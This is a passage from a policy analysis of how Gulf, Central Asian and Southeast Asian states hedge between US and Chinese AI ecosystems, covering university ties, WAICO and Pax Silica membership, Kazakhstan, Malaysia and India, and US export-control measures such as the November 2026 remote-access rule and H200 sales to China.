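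Anyone can check Yu's papers, but they show only that researchers worked together on public science. Outsiders cannot check the missile story, which describes a harmful transfer. A reader who combines the two may become more certain than either one justifies.

### Why the ties last

Talent is the best explanation for the university ties. American security policy has helped Abu Dhabi recruit Chinese scientists, who have faced growing suspicion of espionage in the United States. MBZUAI offers them chips, money and less worry about being suspected. It also pays students' tuition and living costs. The university tells applicants that 80% of its graduates stay in the UAE to work, so the country keeps much of the benefit.

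Cost is another reason to keep these ties. A KAUST staff member told the Financial Times that Chinese universities supplied cheaper interns and students for routine work, such as testing processors and sorting data. Gulf officials have said they are open to working with China on AI "as long as it makes economic sense".

Gulf governments are careful with Beijing because of oil. China is Aramco's largest customer and the biggest importer of Saudi crude. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) noted that the UAE is also close to China economically and keeps military ties with it. Oil sales don't depend on joint AI research, but a public break with Chinese universities and companies could annoy a customer that Saudi Arabia cannot easily replace, while keeping those ties has few drawbacks.

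Gulf states may also keep Chinese ties in case the United States cuts off their access to its technology, but this motive is the hardest to prove. In 2023 Third Way's *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* warned that Gulf states might partly separate their technology from America's if they expected to be denied advanced chips for the long term. Washington has since approved large chip sales, which should have reduced that incentive, but in June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, which should have increased it again.

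The researchers may be the Gulf's most useful insurance against a cut-off. A university whose researchers can adapt Qwen or Llama could keep improving whatever open-weight models were available, using the chips it already had. It would matter little whether they came from China. This benefit may be an unintended result of recruitment, though, and the universities have not described it as their purpose.

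### The case that the ties are shrinking

Some Gulf executives have said they would cut ties with China if Washington asked. In 2024 Amit Midha, the chief executive of Alat, a Saudi investment company with $100 billion in backing, said the company would divest from China if its Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States. Until then, American officials had asked Alat only to keep its manufacturing and supply chains separate, according to the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia AI fund Alat would divest from China if US asked*. Byrne took a similar position at KAUST. On this view, the remaining links date from before the chip controls, and Gulf institutions will drop them as contracts end.

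The American deals could speed this up. Soliman argues that the approvals for G42 and Humain created a "plug-and-play" model for other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. Under that model, security and infrastructure standards steer buyers towards American technology. A data centre designed around those standards would have less need for Chinese suppliers, even without a formal ban.

However, organisations that promise to divest if asked still hold their Chinese ties, and a careful hedger would also keep a tie until Washington named it. Work on AceGPT also continued, and gained a Saudi partner, after people at KAUST had warned about it. Even so, the university ties look more like ordinary recruitment and scientific collaboration than hedging, and most of the telecoms ties seem to remain because the old equipment still works. The case for deliberate hedging is strongest for Prosperity7's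 investment, but it depends on one anonymous remark.

### Data that would separate hedging from leftovers

The most useful measure would be the yearly share of AI papers from KAUST and MBZUAI with at least one co-author at a mainland Chinese institution. It should cover all authors rather than one professor, and classify them by employer rather than surname or birthplace. Researchers could also follow the same group of professors over time, so that hiring people who already have Chinese collaborators isn't mistaken for a change of policy. If the ties are left over from earlier collaborations, the share should fall at least as fast as the worldwide share. Papers take a year or more to appear, so even the 2026 figures will show only part of the effect of the November 2025 chip approvals.

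New commitments would be better evidence of current ties than old ones. MBZUAI's five-year agreement with Beijing Infinite Brain Technology is due to end in March 2028, and a renewal would show an active tie more clearly than the laboratory's existence today. In telecoms, a new Huawei contract for a government AI service would be much stronger evidence of present intentions than Huawei antennas from 2020.

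The timing test set out earlier applies here too. Governments that keep Chinese ties as insurance should have signed more agreements with Chinese labs and cloud companies in the months after the order on Anthropic's models. Ties kept for talent and cost should instead change with salaries, visa rules and prices.

BIS could inspect the access records of Shaheen III if its licence conditions allow it. Records of who used the machine, for which employer and for how long would show whether a Chinese partner was receiving American computing power, which counts of Chinese students and co-authors cannot show.

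## States that join both coalitions or neither

Gulf governments can keep their Chinese ties quiet because most run through universities, telecoms operators and investment funds, but membership of WAICO, the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is public. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica. Malaysia and Indonesia have joined only WAICO, while India, Singapore and the Philippines have joined only Pax Silica.

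### What WAICO's members agree to

Twenty-nine states, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them. Eight more, including Vietnam, Brunei and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

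SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards office in China, lists 37 WAICO signatories. Oman is the only Gulf Arab monarchy among them, with Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain all absent.

According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO's purposes are to develop AI that is available to everyone, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and address AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI, and any state can apply to join. Its functions include matching members that need technology with members that can supply it, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development.

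Members meet in a council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The council may adjust the scale for a country's level of development. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions.

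WAICO membership does not guarantee chips, computing time or access to a model. The organisation may introduce a ministry to a Chinese supplier, but the ministry still has to negotiate and pay. Members are more likely to get training soon, because WAICO has made it a priority. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China had already been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills.

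In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, 孙 and 周 (2026) wrote that membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization does not affect cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on a country's AI development. The larger risk is that members gradually come to depend on Chinese suppliers. SESEC asks whether members with little technical capacity will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. If they do, replacing a Chinese supplier could become expensive even though the agreement permits it.

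The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), and China was the first country to ratify (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). At that point, the agreement still needed two more ratifications. A government that signed in July could please Beijing immediately and delay ratifying until it knew how Washington would react.

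### Membership and access to US chips

Who can buy US chips depends mostly on the country groups in US export rules. BIS drew up these groups long before either organisation existed, and neither organisation decides who can buy the chips. The last column below shows whether BIS enforces its general licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to each country. Separate rules still apply to Chinese-owned buyers and to certain end uses.

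| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | Licence enforced for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | July 2026 | Yes (group D:1) |
| Malaysia | No | July 2026 | No |
| Indonesia | No | July 2026 | No |
| Singapore | December 2025 | No | No |
| Philippines | April 2026 | No | No |
| India | February 2026 | No | No |
| Thailand | No | No | No |
| Oman | No | July 2026 | Yes (group D:4) |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Yes (group D:4) |

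Kazakhstan signed the American declaration and still needs licences to buy chips, while Malaysia and Indonesia signed only the Chinese agreement and generally do not need them. Joining Pax Silica would therefore remove no existing barrier for those two. It might make a future barrier less likely, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

### What Kazakhstan wanted from each side

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by the British defence think tank RUSI, found that no other Pax Silica signatory belonged to WAICO. Singapore is not on the list of WAICO signatories, though it is sometimes described as a member of both.

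Chips are the main thing Kazakhstan wants from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first was delayed while the country waited for a US export licence. In June 2026 the government and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with large power stations. The plan is to spend $10 billion and install 100,000 Nvidia processors. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, called joining Pax Silica "an investment signal", and the government probably hoped that American companies and licensing officials would take it as one.

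China could not easily replace those chips. If all 100,000 were GB300s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Kazakhstan's two main language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on models from Meta. But RUSI says China supplies parts of several layers of the country's technology, so Kazakhstan has reason to stay on good terms with Chinese companies.

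In Shanghai, Kazakhstan gained recognition and a say in WAICO's rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference that followed the signing and spoke before the UN secretary-general. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," he said. Oil provides about half of Kazakhstan's export earnings, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. It set up a presidential AI council in May 2025 and a ministry that September, before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, so the national programme looks more like industrial policy than a response to the order.

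Joining both coalitions fits Kazakhstan's "multi-vector" foreign policy of working with every major power and avoiding heavy dependence on any one. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, so it cannot safely rely on a distant partner alone. It has made easy gestures to Washington before. In November 2025 it joined the Abraham Accords, a US-sponsored set of agreements on relations with Israel, although the two countries had had diplomatic relations since 1992.

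### What Kazakhstan's minerals are worth

Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals because China dominates the supply of many metals that chipmakers need, including tungsten, which connects transistors to the wiring above them. In November 2025, the American investment company Cove Capital agreed to develop two large Kazakh tungsten deposits in a project valued at $1.1 billion. Earlier that year, a Chinese-owned company had begun commercial production at another Kazakh tungsten mine, Boguty.

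Both countries therefore want the ore, but for different reasons. A new mine helps the United States mainly if the metal can reach American customers without passing through a Chinese refinery. Kazakh ore gives China a nearby supply for an industry it already leads, and securing a deposit also keeps it from competitors.

The mining group ERG planned to start producing gallium in Kazakhstan in 2026, at about 15 tonnes a year. That would be about 2% of world output, but China makes nearly all the rest. A small source outside China's control could be worth much more to buyers than its market share suggests, as with the alternative suppliers in Clayton and colleagues' model.

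The total value of these minerals to either side is hard to estimate. A deposit may take many years to develop, and the price of its metal can collapse if China increases its exports. The $1.1 billion for tungsten is a planned investment, so it does not measure what the United States would lose without Kazakhstan.

### What has happened to Kazakhstan since

In August, bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) covered a letter that Washington had drafted but not yet sent, telling partners to choose a side. The article cited an argument that punishing Kazakhstan could defeat the purpose of recruiting it, since Pax Silica is meant to give its members more sources of minerals.

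The data-centre project has continued. Kazakhtelecom, one of its affiliates and Firebird signed an initial agreement on 2 October, and the site is under construction. Madiyev plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Based on the power estimate used earlier for the Gulf, that could power up to about 96,000 GB300s, before allowing for cooling. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, so this is weak evidence that it was penalised.

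Dual membership therefore does not seem to have harmed Kazakhstan much so far, which makes it hard to tell how much the country values its place in WAICO. This would become clearer if US officials made the Ekibastuz licences conditional on leaving. I expect Kazakhstan would then quietly let its membership lapse, because WAICO has no comparable supply of chips. It would be much less willing to give up its wider trade with China.

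### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

Malaysia describes its policy as neutral. A former trade minister said this included access to both Nvidia and Huawei chips (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). Malaysia has far more data centres than Kazakhstan, and its established chip industry does 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging. Electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3% of its exports, so a break with either the United States or China would put a large part of its economy at risk.

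Malaysia's government had trouble exercising that claimed right in 2025. On 19 May Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. BIS had issued its warning about using Ascend chips six days earlier. David Sacks publicly treated the announcement as proof that China was already exporting a full set of AI technology.

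Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explaining why. The trade ministry described the project as a private company's initiative that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The minister may have mistakenly presented a private plan as national policy, or the government may have retreated once Washington noticed. Given how quickly the remarks were withdrawn, American pressure was probably part of the reason, though not necessarily all of it.

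Malaysia was considering Ascend chips again by September 2026, three months after the order on Anthropic's models. The timing fits the theory that buyers look for alternatives after a scare, but a low-priced offer from Huawei could also explain the renewed interest.

### The permit rule and the trade agreement

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, trans-ship or transit high-performance US AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The trade ministry used a catch-all clause in the 2010 strategic trade law that lets it control goods not on the official list. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the US was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, over fears that companies there were sending the chips on to China.

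The permit rule gives Malaysian officials a legal reason to stop a crate of Nvidia servers bound for Shenzhen, but it does not prevent a Chinese company from using servers that stay in Malaysia. The government could therefore cooperate with Washington on smuggling, the most obvious problem, without turning away Chinese tenants.

In a trade agreement signed with the United States on 26 October 2025, Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls and to stop its companies from undermining US controls. In return, the United States set a tariff of 19% on most Malaysian goods and exempted some others. Under another clause, Malaysia is to match certain US trade restrictions imposed for security reasons or agree a timetable for doing so. Malaysian ministers said this clause would apply only where the two countries shared a concern.

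The US Supreme Court weakened the bargain in February 2026 by ruling that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. In March, Malaysian media quoted the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as calling the agreement null and void. The two governments had not yet completed the steps to bring it into force. His remark was not a formal withdrawal, and Washington could ask for the same promises in a later deal. But Malaysia had accepted close alignment on export controls in exchange for tariff relief, and it had less interest in the agreement once it no longer needed that relief.

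### How Malaysian data centres serve both sides

Many of Malaysia's new data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, where land and power are scarcer. The operator typically provides a building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud company installs servers and rents computing power to its customers. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle have announced investments in Malaysia, and CSIS expected ByteDance to become a major tenant.

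The company using the chips in a data centre may not own them. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a US licence to import advanced AI chips, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent has generally not needed one, and could rent its Nvidia servers to a Chinese customer.

The Wall Street Journal described one such case in June 2025. Four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a local data centre, where the engineers could build the model and take the results home. Carrying the data by hand was faster than sending it over the internet and less likely to attract attention.

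A Malaysian data centre operator earns rent from Chinese customers and depends less on American cloud companies. Malaysia also gains jobs and investment, but the government gets little protection against a US cut-off, because a ByteDance contract would not bring in more Nvidia chips if the United States stopped shipments. Chinese customers could also put the operator's chip supply at risk, since a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

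Malaysia's better fallback may be its own chip industry. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that local companies could move from packaging chips to designing them. Wong and colleagues point out that Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. The programme will therefore take a long time to reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

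### Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines

Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed on its behalf, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). He had also led Indonesia's tariff negotiations with Washington, which suggests the government saw no conflict between joining WAICO and negotiating with the United States.

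Indonesia's largest AI project, a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam, depends on American chips. It is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027, more than Kazakhstan plans at Ekibastuz. The Australian company Firmus will operate it with DayOne, a Singapore-based developer that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS. Wong and colleagues describe Indonesia's contribution as land and power. As in the Gulf, hosting the machines will give the government little control over them.

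Singapore was one of the first Pax Silica signatories, but its ministers have said it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral restrictions, such as US export controls. They also said Singapore would not let companies use deception to get around those restrictions. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, accusing them of misleading the suppliers about who would use the machines. Fraud charges allow Singapore to punish such deception under its own law without adopting the US rules.

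Singapore also uses Chinese models. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of Sea-Lion, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used American models. A few weeks later Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. Because Singapore already has its own copy of Qwen, using it may be a more practical hedge than joining WAICO.

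The Philippines has less reason to stay neutral because it is a US treaty ally and its ships regularly confront Chinese vessels in the South China Sea. Its large nickel industry also gives it something to offer Pax Silica, though it has long sold most of its ore to China. Protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila on 13 August. Lim and Cooper's strict definition of hedging would probably exclude the Philippines, since few people doubt which side it would take in a security crisis.

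### Why India joined Pax Silica

India calls its policy strategic autonomy, which means deciding each issue for itself without promising to follow any great power. It buys weapons from both Russia and the United States and belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. India was absent when the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, but signed its declaration in New Delhi on 20 February 2026.

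Officials explained the decision mainly in terms of supply chains. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said that a chip supply chain "can be weaponised", according to The Statesman's *Pax Silica, a slap on China’s face* (2026). India had ten semiconductor plants in development and needed foreign equipment, materials and customers for them. The article also cited China's dominance in rare earths. In 2025, Chinese export restrictions had left Indian carmakers short of magnets.

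For India, joining a US-led group is partly a hedge against China. A country whose main worry is China cutting off supplies has good reason to seek American, Japanese and Australian partners, even if it does not fully trust Washington. India had recent reason for distrust, because in August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, partly as a penalty for buying Russian oil. The two governments reached a framework for an interim trade deal only weeks before India signed the Pax Silica declaration.

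Sergio Gor, the US ambassador, described the partnership as a choice between free nations and "surveillance states". The declaration requires much less, so India could sign without changing its dealings with Russia or China. In January 2025 Vaishnaw had said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers, and nothing in the declaration prevents this.

India has also stayed out of WAICO, though fellow BRICS members Brazil, Russia and South Africa signed. It wants to speak for developing countries on AI itself, and hosted the summit where it joined Pax Silica. A Chinese-led organisation based in Shanghai would compete with India for that role. India's alternative to the United States is therefore mostly domestic, including its chip plants and Indian-language models, though these all still rely heavily on foreign technology.

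India moved closer to Washington by signing the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. It is now harder to describe as neutral on technology, even if it remains independent on energy and defence. A better test of its autonomy would be an American request to restrict something India wants to keep, such as the use of Chinese open-weight models.

### What Southeast Asians told ISEAS

Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks people across Southeast Asia whether the region should align with the United States or China if it had to choose. In the 2026 edition of *The State of Southeast Asia*, about 2,000 respondents from eleven countries preferred China by about 52% to 48%. The United States had led by almost the same margin in 2025, and China by one percentage point in 2024.

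The regional average hides large differences between countries. Clear majorities in Malaysia and Indonesia chose China in both 2025 and 2026, while a large majority in the Philippines chose the United States. ISEAS gives each country equal weight in the average, so Brunei counts as much as Indonesia, which has several hundred times as many people.

The ISEAS survey polls researchers, business people, officials, journalists and staff of non-profit and international organisations. They are better informed than the general public, and some influence policy. But ISEAS does not select them at random, so it cannot give an ordinary margin of error, and a four-point swing could come from a change in who answered.

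The question also leaves out the answer most of these governments would give. In the 2024 edition, when respondents could choose among several ways for the region to respond to US–China rivalry, only 8% said it had to side with one of the two powers. Most preferred to strengthen the region's unity or to continue not taking sides. The forced choice is useful for tracking how attractive each power seems, but much less useful for predicting whether a government will join Pax Silica or buy Huawei chips.

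Survey respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia lean towards China, and both governments signed the WAICO agreement, yet both countries are filling their largest data centres with American chips. These purchases reflect which chips are available more than which power Indonesians or Malaysians prefer.

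## How Washington tries to limit hedging, and whether it works

Washington has leverage over Malaysia and Indonesia, which also work with China, because it can withhold the American chips going into their data centres. US officials have offered partners money and market access, set conditions for particular companies, and written rules that bind foreign firms directly. In 2026 they also drafted a threat to exclude partners that join China's AI organisation. The conditions for particular companies have worked best so far, partly because a company can see exactly what it has to give up.

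### Rewards for partners

Washington has promised Pax Silica members investment and faster trade. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In June Helberg announced a platform that would check cargo in advance and speed up shipments between trusted partners, as The National (2026) reported. The department then invited bids for a pilot in Panama, worth up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) noted that the pilot's public listing gave its estimated funding as $0. As of 17 November, the outlet could not establish that anyone had received money from either scheme.

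Even paying out the department's whole $250 million would equal a fortieth of the planned investment in Kazakhstan's Ekibastuz data centre. Chips and access to the American market matter more to partners. In January, Helberg said tariffs were probably the administration's "biggest source of leverage" and that he was discussing preferential access for partners, especially for minerals. But such a bargain can quickly lose its value, as Malaysia's did once the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs.

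### Conditions for particular companies

G42 removed its Huawei equipment when Washington made that a condition of Microsoft's investment, and KAUST's president signalled that the university would drop Chinese partners to protect its chip supply. Both institutions wanted a specific American product and seemed likely to secure it by giving up a specific Chinese tie.

This approach gives Washington no leverage over a company that does not want American chips, and officials have to check what happens after the deal. G42's Chinese investments, for example, moved to another Abu Dhabi firm with the same patron. A company that complies also loses bargaining power, as G42's terms in the July 2026 UAE rule suggest.

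### Rules for Chinese-owned companies abroad

BIS can also restrict a company in a third country without asking that country's government. It did so in September 2025 with the ownership rule that covered Nexperia, but Washington soon suspended the rule in a deal with Beijing. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China agreed in return to suspend its new rare-earth controls and to issue general licences for several minerals, which would cover American users and their suppliers worldwide. The US suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

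The suspension showed allied governments that Washington might trade away a security rule when its own supplies were at risk. An ally could anger Beijing by enforcing such a rule and then see Washington drop it.

Some of the leakage that worries Washington began with its own announcements. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, some sellers seem to have thought they no longer needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS told exporters on 31 May 2026 that this licence requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. BIS also let existing data centres keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Holland & Knight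 (2026). If chips did reach Chinese subsidiaries in that year, unclear American policy was probably as much to blame as any Malaysian wish to hedge.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the loophole that let Chinese companies rent AI chips they could not import, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS then acted through regulation. It released a rule on 15 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that it took effect four days later. (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay instead.)

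Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence for advanced AI chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies regardless of the data centre's location or its owner's nationality. An operator in Johor that wants more Nvidia chips may therefore have to choose between those chips and a large Chinese tenant.

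BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that companies there would divert them. This ended the licence-free access that the four Southeast Asian countries had had since May 2025. Qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but the seller must report the shipments.

| Country newly covered | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
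|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | No |

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day that BIS released the rule. The fraud case there over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips gave BIS a plausible reason to include Singapore, but being a founding member of Pax Silica evidently did not protect it. Malaysia was also on the list, despite having its own permit rule.

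The rule's remote-access provision probably discourages hedging, because an operator can avoid trouble by limiting its Chinese business. But the licence requirement for the five countries applies even to companies with no Chinese customers. In the hedging model, that raises the risk of a cut-off whatever the buyer does, which probably gives its government more reason to look for a fallback.

The exemption for American companies could change who runs the region's data centres. Apparently, Microsoft can keep bringing chips into Johor without a licence, while the Australian and Singaporean companies behind Indonesia's Batam campus would need one. Washington would find American operators easier to supervise, but Indonesia would depend even more on US law.

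Politics in Washington may have influenced the timing. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia three days before the release, amid a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. BIS (2026) also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. To predict the next change, Malaysia's government would have to follow several American agencies and a corporate scandal as well as its own compliance record.

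### From "purity test" to picking a side

An interviewer at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Helberg on 29 January 2026 about partners that had courted both American and Chinese business. He replied that many countries had gone through phases when doing so was politically acceptable. If Washington applied a "purity test", he said, "you would quickly run out of friends". He described his approach as "trust but verify", with strict standards and technical safeguards.

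A journalist asked whether mineral-rich countries with good relations with China, including Kazakhstan and Indonesia, were too "on the fence" to join Pax Silica. Helberg said probably not, arguing that the United States had to "meet people where they are" and that minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. Kazakhstan joined in June, on terms that seemed to fit his answer.

Its signing of the WAICO agreement in July changed the mood. On 14 August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of June's AI Opportunity statement, a wider group than Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, according to GDN Online's version of the Reuters report. They said signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own". The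 draft did not mention China, but Reuters reported that Washington meant to exclude countries that joined Beijing's framework.

Helberg's January remarks do not quite contradict the draft letter, because he was mostly forgiving past business with China, while the letter concerned a new commitment to a Chinese-led organisation. But his answer about undecided countries implied that a mineral supplier could stay close to both the US and China, and the letter made no allowance for this.

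Washington does not appear to have sent the letter. Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send it or whether they would change it first, and the draft was undated. Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, still described it as unsent on 17 August, and there was no public sign of a final version in the autumn. Officials may have delivered the message privately, or the leak may have persuaded them to drop it.

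Foreign governments therefore had no formal demand to answer. China's embassy in Washington said politicising technology would "stifle global AI advances". The Kazakh embassy did not respond to Reuters, and Kazakhstan stayed in both organisations. No government is known to have left WAICO or stayed out of it because of the draft.

The threat of expulsion was also weaker than it sounded. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, describes the main benefit of Pax Silica as access to shared investment opportunities. An expelled country would not automatically lose access to chips. Malaysia and Indonesia had never joined, so expulsion could not affect them. The United States would also risk losing Kazakhstan's help in finding minerals outside China.

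### The San Francisco Declaration

Three months later, Washington formed a smaller group instead of expelling anyone. At a retreat for Pax Silica's founders on 15 November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines what the members want to protect. The original declaration had left this vague. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the main terms, including "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's new phrase for advanced AI.

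The signatories agreed on two categories. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capability that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate supply chains. Helberg had asked for such a baseline in January. He said Washington did not want to integrate its supply chains with a partner and then read that a foreign military owned the partner's biggest port.

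The declaration proposes five working groups, on the following subjects:

1. Policies that encourage AI innovation
2. Adoption of AI in important industries
3. Cooperation across the technology supply chain
4. "Safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
5. Security and resilience

The fifth group and the shared definitions are the most relevant to hedging. They could lead governments to screen Chinese investment in a port or to treat the same technology as sensitive. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their own national policies. The published terms don't require a member to leave another organisation or give up a Chinese supplier, and Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration leaves implementation open.

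All ten signatories were already outside WAICO, so the declaration did not make any of them choose. It may still put pressure on Kazakhstan if the inner group later gets better access to chips or investment. In *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), 金融界 expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but on 25 November Science and Technology Daily still counted the United States and nine partners in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that leaving China out would raise costs and that its members' companies would lose customers.

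The ten governments signed the pact just before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) noted. They promised to protect sensitive technology without knowing what Washington might offer Beijing that week.

### Selling H200s to China

On 8 December 2025, four days before the launch of Pax Silica, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS put this into effect on 15 January. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such licences and began reviewing applications case by case.

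The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same score as the H100, so by Epoch AI's ratings it is about twice as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached many conditions to chip sales to China. A seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and cannot send China more than half as much processing performance as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must explain how it will keep military users from gaining remote access. BIS still refuses shipments from other countries by default, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff. The law firm ArentFox Schiff doubted whether Beijing would let its companies buy the chips on these terms.

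These sales make it harder for Washington to ask allies for restraint, including over ASML's older machines. The government's share of the proceeds makes the policy look commercial, whatever the security reasons for it. Since 19 November, a Malaysian company with no Chinese links has also needed a licence to buy the same chip.

The administration can reasonably argue that selling H200 chips to China is consistent with refusing to sell it lithography machines. A Chinese company that buys H200s still needs Nvidia for the next generation, whereas a factory that buys lithography machines can produce chips for years and reduce China's dependence. This argument is much weaker when Washington asks partners to keep Chinese customers out of their data centres. If China can safely own H200s under supervision, a Malaysian operator could fairly ask why a Chinese company should not rent the same chips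 in Johor, where American officials might find them easier to inspect.

### The Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts

Some members of Congress want to limit the administration's discretion. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require sellers of advanced AI chips to include a way to verify each chip's location and to tell BIS about signs of diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can review arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill by a large majority in January 2026.

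Hancock reported that after Huang's resignation, lawmakers pushed to add both acts to the annual defence bill alongside the MATCH Act. The South China Morning Post reported that the text released on 8 December contained three chip-export measures, so the two besides the MATCH Act were probably these acts. Neither act was law by 9 December.

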